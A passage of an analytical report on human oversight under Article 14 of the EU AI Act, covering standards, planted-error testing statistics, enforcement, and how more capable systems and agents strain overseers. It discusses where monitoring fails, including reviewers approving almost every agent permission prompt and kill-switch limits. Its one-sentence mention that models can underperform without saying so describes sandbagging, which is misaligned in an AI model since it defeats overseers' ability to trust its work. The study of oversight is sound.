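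That first standard, EN 18286, gives a rough idea of the timing. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. The finished text was out by July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. If the human oversight standard moves at the same pace, it would gain legal effect in late July 2027. Providers of benefits systems would then have about four months to redesign a product around it before Article 14 starts to apply to them, which is little time.

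To speed up delayed AI standards, the standards bodies can skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive and deal with comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they use this procedure here, a weakness that commenters found in the bias test could remain in the first edition. The European Commission must still check a standard's substance before citing it, so faster adoption does not guarantee legal effect.

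Critics also object that the public knows little about who writes these standards. The joint committee includes experts from industry, civil society and academia. In May 2025 a complainant asked the European Commission for documents on the experts' affiliations, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint has some force. Experts who set how many errors an overseer may miss are settling a question about people's rights, so the public should be able to learn whether they work for companies that sell the systems. People must also pay to read the draft, which DIN sells from €105.20.

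The European Commission's planned guidelines are a separate project, which can explain Article 14 but does not create a presumption of conformity. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), published in January, said that guidance on the high-risk requirements would follow during the year. In May, the Commission's draft classification guidelines still referred to that guidance as future work.

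### What two authorities ask for as evidence

Until a standard is in place, providers can use guidance from public authorities. AESIA's guide covers Article 14 directly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, is for EU institutions that use ADM, and the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance tool.

| | AESIA | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | 32 kinds of document, mostly manuals and statements of requirements | Self-assessment of working practices |
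| Planted errors | Only in test environments | Regularly, if this harms neither operators' performance nor the people affected |
| Records | The system's proposal and the person's final decision | All overrides, plus a sample of decision logs, for example 10% |
| Measurements | Analysis of people's responses to planted errors | Detection rate, override frequency and reaction time |
| Outside review | Documents for the authorities that assess compliance | Independent audit that includes the operators' role |

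AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. In its benefits example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to notice this and enter the correct range. The deployer then analyses the officials' responses to judge whether its staff can oversee the system.

But in its list of documents, AESIA asks for manuals that describe this mode, not for the results. An agency could submit the manuals without disclosing that its handlers had missed most of the planted errors. The EDPS comes closer to measuring effectiveness because it asks organisations to define indicators such as the detection rate and report them to management. It also recommends workload limits, periodic decisions without the system's help, and a right to stop the system without fear of reprisal.

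Sources disagree about testing human oversight in live systems, and both sides have good reasons. AESIA worries that an error planted in a working system could cause a real one, for example if a false repayment order reached a claimant. A test environment avoids that risk, but people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully. A benefits agency could plant errors in the normal queue if its software stopped those claims from triggering payments or letters, and if handlers knew that such tests happened but not when.

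The European Data Protection Supervisor says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed. Many successful corrections can therefore be evidence of both alert staff and a bad product.

### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test for compliance. An auditor could use a checklist based on Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

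Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already use them for other products. They work well for some parts of Article 14, such as the stop control, which an inspector can find and press. They are a poor test of awareness and understanding, since a signed training record does not show that a handler can recognise when the system has misread back pay. Adding more items helps only up to a point, because an auditor could keep adding requirements for skills, shift lengths and working conditions indefinitely.

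Experiments measure what people do, but specialists must design them and interpret the results. Langer and colleagues point out that findings from one setting may not apply in another, and that it is unclear whether an organisation must repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. A small provider may be unable to afford such testing. Some questions also have no agreed right answer to test against, such as which of several conflicting definitions of fairness a hiring system should meet.

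Without testable standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Setting a pass mark before the test makes this harder.

They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. Combining them is sensible, but an unclear result is a poor trigger, because the worst case may be an office that gets a clear pass on every item although nobody reads the files. It would be better to require a small experiment wherever a missed error could cause serious harm, and to use the checklist for features that an inspector can verify by looking.

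### What 40 out of 50 means

Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong recommendations among a handler's claims, and she catches and corrects 40. Her measured detection rate is 80%, but her real rate could be higher or lower because 50 errors are only a sample. One common method, the Wilson interval, gives the range as:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate of 0.8, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the pass mark were 75%, the agency could not be confident that she had met it.

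| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Larger tests are more precise but take longer. If one recommendation in 20 is a planted error, a handler has to review 1,000 recommendations to see 50 errors, which takes about 28 working days at 36 a day. The agency could finish in three days by planting an error in every second recommendation, but the handler would soon expect errors and look harder for them.

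The detection rate also doesn't measure how many correct recommendations she changes. A handler who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. The test also includes 950 correct recommendations, assuming for simplicity that the system makes no errors of its own. She corrects 40 errors, so if she wrongly changes more than 40 of the 950, about 4%, there are more wrong decisions after her review than before it. Those decisions may still do less harm, since wrongly cancelling a valid demand costs the agency money, while wrongly confirming an invalid one can put a household into debt.

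An average can hide a weakness on one type of error. Suppose 30 of the planted errors are wrong sums and 20 involve back pay. If she catches 29 of the wrong sums and 11 of the back-pay errors, her total is still 40, but she catches only 55% of the back-pay errors. With only 20 such cases, the interval is wide, from about 34% to 74%.

The same happens when an agency pools results across its staff. If ten handlers each receive five planted errors, eight might catch all five and two might catch none. The agency has again caught 40 out of 50, but claimants whose files go to those two handlers have no protection. The formula is also unreliable here because it treats the 50 results as independent.

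Most importantly, testers can plant only errors they have thought of. If they don't know that a foreign surname raises a claimant's score, they won't plant a case to test for it, and even a perfect result would not show that handlers could detect the pattern.

A test also measures oversight only during the period it covers. Handlers may be less careful a year later, after thousands of recommendations that were nearly all correct. The EDPS therefore recommends repeated exercises, and a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

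### Who checks the system before the sale

Under Article 43 of the Act, most Annex III systems need no outside approval. The provider of a benefits system, for example, checks its own compliance, draws up the technical documentation, and signs a declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements. An agency can therefore buy the system before anyone independent has checked whether the provider misjudged how handlers will use the screen.

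The rule is stricter for biometric systems, which providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise the assessment must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For systems meant for the police or for migration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A delay to the human oversight standard could therefore mean more outside scrutiny for biometric systems, but not for benefits systems.

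AI in products covered by Annex I goes through the assessment that product law already requires. A notified body that examines a smart insulin pump as a medical device would also consider whether patients and doctors can oversee its AI.

Outside assessment would help most if the assessor tested people as well as documents. Before a camera system is sold, a notified body can confirm that it withholds alerts until two reviewers have answered, but not that a football club using it will choose capable reviewers.

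### Inspections and fines

Once a system is in use, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, examine the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. If the oversight screen is badly designed, such an order may matter more than a fine because it protects future claimants.

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers that break their obligations, which include Article 14, and for deployers that break Article 26. For large companies the limit is the higher of the two amounts, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower, so a provider with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000.

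These are maximum amounts, and authorities must take the circumstances into account. The penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, but authorities cannot fine anyone for breaching Article 14 until that article applies. For benefits systems, that will be December 2027 at the earliest.

Each member state decides whether, and how far, authorities can fine public bodies. If a private lender and a public benefits office neglected the people overseeing their AI systems in the same way, only the lender might be fined. Some countries may see little point in moving money from one public budget to another, but without fines they need another way to make public agencies change their practice.

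### When oversight exists only on paper

Suppose an inspector finds complete manuals, signed training records and a named handler for every decision, but learns that the handlers approve each claim in 20 seconds. If the software makes a proper review impossible, for example by hiding the wage records, the provider is the obvious party to sanction. If the software works well but the agency has assigned too few people, the agency is the obvious party. If the provider's instructions caused the understaffing, both may be responsible, for the reasons given earlier, and the authority can act against both.

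The Act does not provide for fining the handler personally for poor oversight, though her employer could still discipline her. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. If the handler made an error because she had only four minutes per claim, replacing her will not prevent the next one. The EDPS recommends that organisations respond to a failure by looking for its underlying causes instead of a scapegoat.

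It is difficult to prove that oversight existed in name only. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see procedure, such as who had the task and what training they received, but cannot directly see whether they were able to overturn an output. This is true when the regulator relies only on documents, but it can also observe the work or ask for a test with planted errors.

Ordinary logs may not show whether a human was able to intervene. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers what a record must contain to establish this. A log that shows only what the system did, when, and whether it had permission is not enough. The record must also show who had authority to intervene at that moment and how much time they had.

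In the benefits office, a log might show that a handler approved a repayment order at 10:14. If it also showed that the system had displayed the claim at 10:13 and that only her manager could reject it, an inspector would know that she had about a minute to review the claim and no real power over the outcome. Janssen acknowledges that even a complete record can be false, and that the decisions it records can be incompetent. The argument rests on logic and has not yet been tested. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of record and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly.

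If the provider followed a cited standard, the system is presumed to conform, so the authority needs good evidence to show that it falls short. Suppose trained handlers with enough time caught only ten of 50 errors planted in a realistic test. That is a detection rate of 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 33%, and the provider would struggle to argue that oversight was effective. If handlers caught 40 when they had ten minutes but only ten when they had four, the result would suggest that the agency was understaffed or that the provider had never told it how long a review takes.

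People harmed by failed oversight may also sue. The EU has no special liability law for AI, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for one in February 2025. Member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. Bauer notes that it includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The directive could help a patient injured by an insulin pump that gave no usable warning, but not a claimant who repaid €2,300 she did not owe, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

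## What more capable systems do to each duty

The Commission drafted Article 14 in 2021, and its duties will first apply to systems far more capable than those its drafters knew. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, reach its answers by reasoning that the overseer cannot check, handle more cases in less time, or carry out a task over many steps instead of making a single recommendation. A new version of a product may do all four, but they strain different duties.

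| Change | Example in a benefits office | Duties under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | One recommendation in 100 is wrong, down from one in ten | Staying aware of automation bias; overriding outputs |
| Reasoning the overseer cannot check | A recommendation rests on 400 pages of records | Understanding the system; interpreting its output |
| Greater speed and volume | The system handles 3,600 claims a day, up from 360 | Monitoring the system; stopping it in time |
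| Action over many steps | The system writes to employers, changes records and sends demands by itself | Reversing outputs; halting in a safe state |

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A handler who reviews recommendations can correct wrong ones, but she can also spoil right ones. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. The share of wrong decisions after her review is:

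*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Her review lowers the total number of errors only if *e* · *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) · *f*.

Suppose handlers catch half of all errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations. For 10,000 recommendations, the results are:

| System's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions after review |
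|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 (6.8%) |
| 4% | 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 (3.9%) |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 (about 2.5%) |

Review stops helping when the system's error rate falls below *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8% here. Better detection alone would not make review helpful in the last row, because even handlers who caught all 100 errors would add 198 new ones. Handlers would have to cut their false overrides to about one in 200 to break even.

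Greater accuracy complicates the duty on automation bias. A warning that makes handlers more suspicious may help when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but when only one in 100 is wrong, nearly every recommendation they doubt will be right.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. But in this example, claimants get fewer wrong decisions, 248 instead of 680, even though the handlers now do more harm than good. Outcomes would get worse only if vigilance fell faster than the error rate. If the system's error rate fell from 10% to 8% and handlers responded by catching only one error in ten, 7.2% of decisions would be wrong even if handlers never overturned a correct one. That could happen after a small improvement, but it is less likely after a large one.

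Two-person verification has the same problem, and Article 14(5) leaves less room to adapt to it. Suppose the football club's cameras improve until they produce one false alert a season instead of 100, and still produce ten correct ones. Two independent reviewers like those in the earlier example would almost certainly stop the false alert, but they would also reject about two of the correct ones. The club would still have to use two reviewers. That may well be right, because ejecting an innocent spectator is worse than letting in two banned fans.

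### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. At an error rate of 1%, handlers add about four errors for each one they correct. Their review is still worthwhile if wrongly confirming a repayment demand does more than four times as much harm as wrongly cancelling one, which is plausible for a household without savings.

The false override rate also depends on why handlers override. A handler who overrides because of a payslip the system was not given is much less likely to be wrong than one who acts on a hunch. As the system becomes more accurate, the value of review depends more on facts the system lacks, such as what the claimant explains on the phone.

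An accurate decision can also be unlawful. The calculation counts a repayment demand as correct whenever the claimant was overpaid, even if the system singled her out because of her foreign surname.

Finally, *d* and *f* will probably change as the system improves. Handlers who come to trust it should make fewer false overrides, but they may also stop checking its recommendations carefully. If they caught 20% of errors and wrongly changed 0.2% of correct recommendations, then with a system error rate of 1% they would introduce about as many errors as they corrected, and the agency would be paying ten handlers without improving accuracy.

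### How people and AI perform together

Researchers can test part of this by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combined such comparisons from 106 experiments dating from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. There was no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

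The result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better.

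Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, compared with 0.23 before. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the same pattern has now appeared separately with older and generative AI.

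The new estimates have weaknesses. Results varied greatly between experiments, only a minority tested the AI alone, and the human checks on the automated pipeline were small. The experiments also measured average performance, whereas an overseer's task under Article 14 is to reduce harm. An overseer who slightly lowers average performance but stops a disastrous output could still be effective.

Medicine shows how wide the gap in ability between AI systems and people can become. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients step by step. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard published cases. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the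 physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists, and hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

These figures compare physicians with the system and do not measure how well physicians would oversee it, but they do show the difficulty an overseer would face. A generalist who overrode the system every time she disagreed with it would score 36%, the same as she would alone, while one who never overrode it would keep its 83% but correct none of its errors. To improve on the system, she would have to know which of her disagreements to act on.

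In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The participants did better on only one of the eight sets of questions, by one question out of 60.

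Participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on about 78%. A rule based on their confidence reached only 69.3% accuracy, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Experts would have more to contribute than online participants, but the agency would still need a way to tell when to follow their judgment over the model's.

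### Rare errors and fading skills

A handler who reviews 36 recommendations a day encounters about 18 errors in a five-day week if the system is wrong 10% of the time, and about two if it is wrong 1% of the time. Psychologists have long known that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A test by the AI company Anthropic suggests that the effect can be severe. Its product Claude Code writes software and, in one mode, asks permission before running each command. In the test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the usual one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

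An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review the commands that the check let through would have added very little.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most human approvals with the automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work. The figures also omit how many safe commands the testers and the automated check each blocked. These points may explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but probably not most of it. A benefits handler has more reason to care than a paid tester, but she also sees thousands of recommendations a year.

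There is less evidence on whether people lose skills by relying on AI, the danger Martínez Cristóbal warned of. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. A more accurate system could plausibly make the problem worse, because a handler who rarely sees a misread back payment gets little practice at recognising one.

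If skills do fade, the agency's duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent overseers becomes harder to meet over time. A handler who was competent when the system arrived may no longer be competent three years later, and her old training certificate would not show the change.

### Reasoning that the overseer cannot check

A capable system may also be hard to follow because it takes more into account than a handler can. The length of its reasoning matters less than the kind of claim she has to verify. Suppose it reads 400 pages of a claimant's records and recommends repayment. The handler can check in a minute whether the March payment matches an invoice on page 212, but to check that nothing in the file explains the payment, she has to read the whole file.

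A physician overseeing MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, would face a similar problem. According to 박, several AI "doctors" each propose a diagnosis, then debate and test the proposals before the system settles on an answer. The physician could read the whole exchange and still lack the specialist knowledge to tell which side had the better argument.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of helping people answer the questions on which the model was least confident. In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions, and participants did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong.

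The second method split each question into parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but not on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. Splitting the review of a 400-page file into small questions might help a handler in the same way, provided one of the questions concerns the actual mistake.

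Models can also underperform without saying so, and an overseer who cannot follow the reasoning is unlikely to notice.

These problems do more than higher accuracy alone to make the duties to understand the system and interpret its output harder to meet. Explanation methods do not remove them, for the reasons given earlier. An agency can still measure how often the system is right if the truth eventually comes out, as when an employer confirms a payment. If nobody ever learns the right answer, neither the handler nor the provider can know the system's limits.

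### Speed and volume

If the benefits system handles 3,600 claims a day, ten-minute reviews take 600 hours, which is six hours each for 100 handlers. An agency with ten handlers can review one claim in ten. Even if they catch half the errors in the claims they review, they catch only 5% of all errors. The agency could instead review every claim for one minute, but people failed at this task when they had four minutes.

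High volume makes a system harder to monitor, while high speed makes the stop function less effective. An agency can leave a large pile of recommendations until morning, but if the system in the earlier stop-button example worked three times as fast, it would send 900 repayment orders instead of 300 before the supervisor could stop it.

High volume has one advantage for oversight. A mistake that affects 1% of claims appears in 36 files a day instead of about four, so someone who checks the totals can spot it sooner. This helps future claimants more than the 36 people who got a wrong decision that day.

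### Article 14 applied to agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to take actions with little human input along the way. In the €2,300 case, an agent might notice the March payment, email the claimant's employer, get no reply, record the money as undeclared wages and send the repayment demand. By the time a handler saw the result, the agent would have taken three actions based on a misread payment.

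Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time. A system can therefore be so accurate at each step that reviewing single steps does more harm than good, while reviewing the finished task is still worthwhile. An agent that corrects its own mistakes would do better than 82%.

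Article 14 covers an agent if it serves a high-risk use. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats agents as covered by the existing definitions of AI systems and models, but describes the Commission's regulatory considerations as "only preliminary". The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 extend their rule on combined modules to linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose. Nugteren welcomes this extension in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, but points out that it does not cover agents from separate organisations that cause harm by interacting when none of them serves a high-risk purpose.

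*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) is a poor fit for agents because it assumes that people can understand what a system is doing in real time, and that they can halt it and reverse its actions. The paper also argues that emergency kill switches may fail because someone has to specify their triggers in advance, and that restoring an earlier state may fail because some actions leave no safe state to return to.

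Their objection to kill switches applies to automatic ones. The stop control in Article 14(4)(e) is operated by a person, who can use it for reasons nobody foresaw, provided somebody is watching the system. The objection about restoring an earlier state is harder to answer. The agency can correct its own records and refund the money, but the employer will still know that one of its staff was investigated for benefit fraud.

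Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act does not require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too strong, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and those instructions must describe the measures. Their point about information is stronger, because companies that build agents on someone else's model face the same lack of technical detail as the providers of hiring software discussed earlier.

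*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reads Article 14 as more compatible with agents. It distinguishes between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while the agent acts and monitoring it continuously. If an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk, a person must be able to step in before it happens. Article 14(4) does not always require prior approval for other actions, so the provider must use its risk assessment to decide where approval is necessary.

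They also suggest that when a person has to approve an action, the agent should pause only the steps that depend on it, so that approvals don't stall the rest of the work. For example, while a handler decides whether to email the employer, the agent could continue checking the claimant's rent.

Nannini and colleagues' strictest conclusion is that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift, meaning gradual changes in how it behaves. For example, an agent that remembers earlier cases may treat claims differently in June from how it treated them in the provider's January tests. They described this conclusion in April 2026 as the current legal position, but since the postponement it will matter from December 2027 at the earliest. The conclusion seems right, because an overseer cannot properly understand an agent's limits if they keep changing without the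 provider's knowledge.

Finding out what went wrong is difficult even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues on failures in multi-agent systems, in which the best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15–30% of them. Newer models would probably do better than this, but a handler with ten minutes per claim would not. The duty to detect and address anomalies may therefore require giving her tools that trace errors, as well as a readable log.

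### How people supervise agents in practice

The best available data on how people oversee agents comes from Anthropic and mostly concerns programmers, so it is only a rough guide to a benefits office. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Most commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to one decision about the whole task than to dozens of small ones.

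Users' habits also change with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they do so over 40% of the time. The share of turns in which they interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in experienced users' method of oversight, from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). That is plausible, but an interruption does not show that the user caught a dangerous mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

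Human supervision was also less common on harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, but in only 67% of highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures rely on a Claude model's classifications, and some customers may review the work later in ways Anthropic cannot see.

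If handlers behave like these programmers, an agency that relies on step-by-step approval can expect them to approve almost everything and eventually ask to switch the prompts off. The agency would then have weak oversight, though its long record of approvals would make that oversight look strong.

### Whether the duties can adapt

Article 14 does not require a person to check every output, except under the two-person rule. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can therefore replace review of every output with firm limits on the system's actions, checks on a sample of decisions and alerts about doubtful cases. Even the draft standard allows for cases where people cannot intervene in real time.

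Alerts can considerably change how many errors human review corrects and adds. Suppose the earlier system, which makes 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations, flags 1,000 claims that contain 80 of those errors. If handlers review only the flagged claims, with the same detection and false override rates as before, they correct 40 errors and add about 18.

| Who reviews what | Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions |
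|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 0 | 100 |
| Handlers review everything | 10,000 | 248 |
| Handlers review well-chosen alerts | 1,000 | 78 |
| Handlers review the same number at random | 1,000 | 115 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives some support for relying on that signal. In its experiment, several AI systems were each right 66% of the time, but some were better than others at showing high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. People who worked with these better systems more often outperformed both their own first answers and the AI. In contrast, Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence was of little use for deciding when to ask a person. A provider that relies on alerts therefore has to test its own system to show that the alerts find most of the errors.

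Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. Asking about an unclear request is easier than recognising a mistake, and the agent that misread the back pay had no reason to think anything was unclear.

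Sampling works even when the system is confidently wrong. If the agency carefully re-examines 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds ten errors, the real error rate probably lies between 0.5% and 1.8%. If a repeat a month later finds 40, something has changed, and a supervisor can stop the system without knowing why. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight systemic, and it does not help a claimant whose file is not in the sample.

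Approval can remain for the few actions that need it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 10,000 actions would make 80 requests for approval, few enough for someone to read properly. The share would probably be higher in a benefits office, where many actions involve letters and payments to people outside the office.

This adaptation leaves some claimants less protected than a reader of Article 14 might expect. In the example with well-chosen alerts, 20 people receive a wrong demand that no handler looked at, and they would have to notice the mistake themselves and complain. The agency can correctly answer that full review would have produced more wrong decisions in total, but someone who owes nothing would still have to prove it.

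The calculation does not show that a sufficiently accurate system needs no override. Handlers who rarely override add few errors, and a handler who has found the payslip still needs a way to use it. "Commensurate" also covers autonomy, not just risk. If a provider's new version is ten times as accurate but now sends the demands by itself, the provider must consider both changes when it decides how much oversight to build in.

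## Proposals for keeping oversight workable

Article 14 seldom requires a person to check every output, so providers and deployers can organise oversight in other ways. Researchers have proposed testing overseers before a system goes live, building in checks on them, and giving them different work or better tools. Others defend having a person judge each case, even if this leads to more mistakes.

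### Requiring proof before use

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents on the subject, including 23 laws and bills. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight achieves its aims, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. Green thinks these policies can do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

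Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency must first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show that its overseers can do their job and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the agency cannot do this, or if the algorithm violates fundamental rights, it may not use the algorithm, even with human oversight. The agency then publishes its justification and waits for public review and democratic approval before using the algorithm.

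A benefits agency could collect the evidence by having some case handlers decide old claims alone while others use the system, with planted errors among its recommendations. Suppose handlers decide 80% of claims correctly alone and 83% with the system, but catch only one planted error in five. The system improves their decisions, but they are not overseeing it effectively, so Green's rule would forbid its use. Handlers would then decide alone, and the share of claims decided wrongly would rise from 17% to 20%.

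This is a real drawback, but it need not last. An agency that fails the test can give handlers more time or a better screen and try again. It would have little reason to make those changes if nobody ever refused approval. The rule makes most sense for decisions like repayment demands, where mistakes do serious harm and the agency can keep using its old procedure until it passes.

Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard than the test, because a council whose voters resent benefit claimants might approve a harsh system. A trial measures how handlers behave in their first weeks with a system, so its results can go out of date. Approval should therefore expire after a year or two.

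Article 14 allows an agency to demand trial results but does not require it to. The Act's closest requirement is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which does not have to include a trial. A government could make trial results a condition of its own purchases. A national law banning every untested system would be easier to challenge than a purchasing condition, because one purpose of the Act is to stop member states from passing different rules.

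### Checking the overseers

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", an approach that assumes some overseers will fail because they lack skill or have the wrong incentives. It borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against bad officials and so give people good reason to trust the system as a whole.

Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. Like Green, Laux wants agencies to justify their oversight with evidence. Agencies should also publish how their oversight works and how well it performs, and the people affected should be able to challenge it. Reviewers should serve limited terms, make some decisions in groups, and have limited powers so that someone else can check them.

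The limited terms are mainly for outside auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract next year. Laux acknowledges the trade-off that auditors who leave after two years take their knowledge of the system with them. An agency could reduce this loss by replacing half the audit team at a time.

Laux argues that two people are too few to gain much from combining their judgements, and proposes adding a third person to the two-person rule for biometric identification. Whether this helps depends on how many of the three must confirm a match. In the football club example, requiring two confirmations from three people let through more than twice as many false matches as requiring both people in a pair to confirm.

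Baum and Laux address the related problem that a case handler often helps make the decision she is supposed to oversee. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, and designing the system to show the handler when her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For example, if a handler approves a repayment demand but a simple calculation from the wage records finds no overpayment, the screen could alert her.

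This approach has the advantage that nobody needs to predict how overseers will fail. However, adding reviewers does not make any of them more competent. If the second reviewer sees the same screen and trusts the same score, the agency pays for a second review that repeats the first one's mistake. Laux is also more confident that the principles will improve incentives than competence.

Article 14 allows all of these measures but requires only one, the two-person rule. A deployer can adopt the others under its freedom to organise its own staff.

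### Watching totals instead of single cases

An agency could also have handlers check random samples of recommendations instead of reviewing every one. They would compare error rates between groups of claimants, look for patterns in complaints and ask for changes when something looked wrong. This would free them from a task that people tend to do badly and let them find problems that no single file shows.

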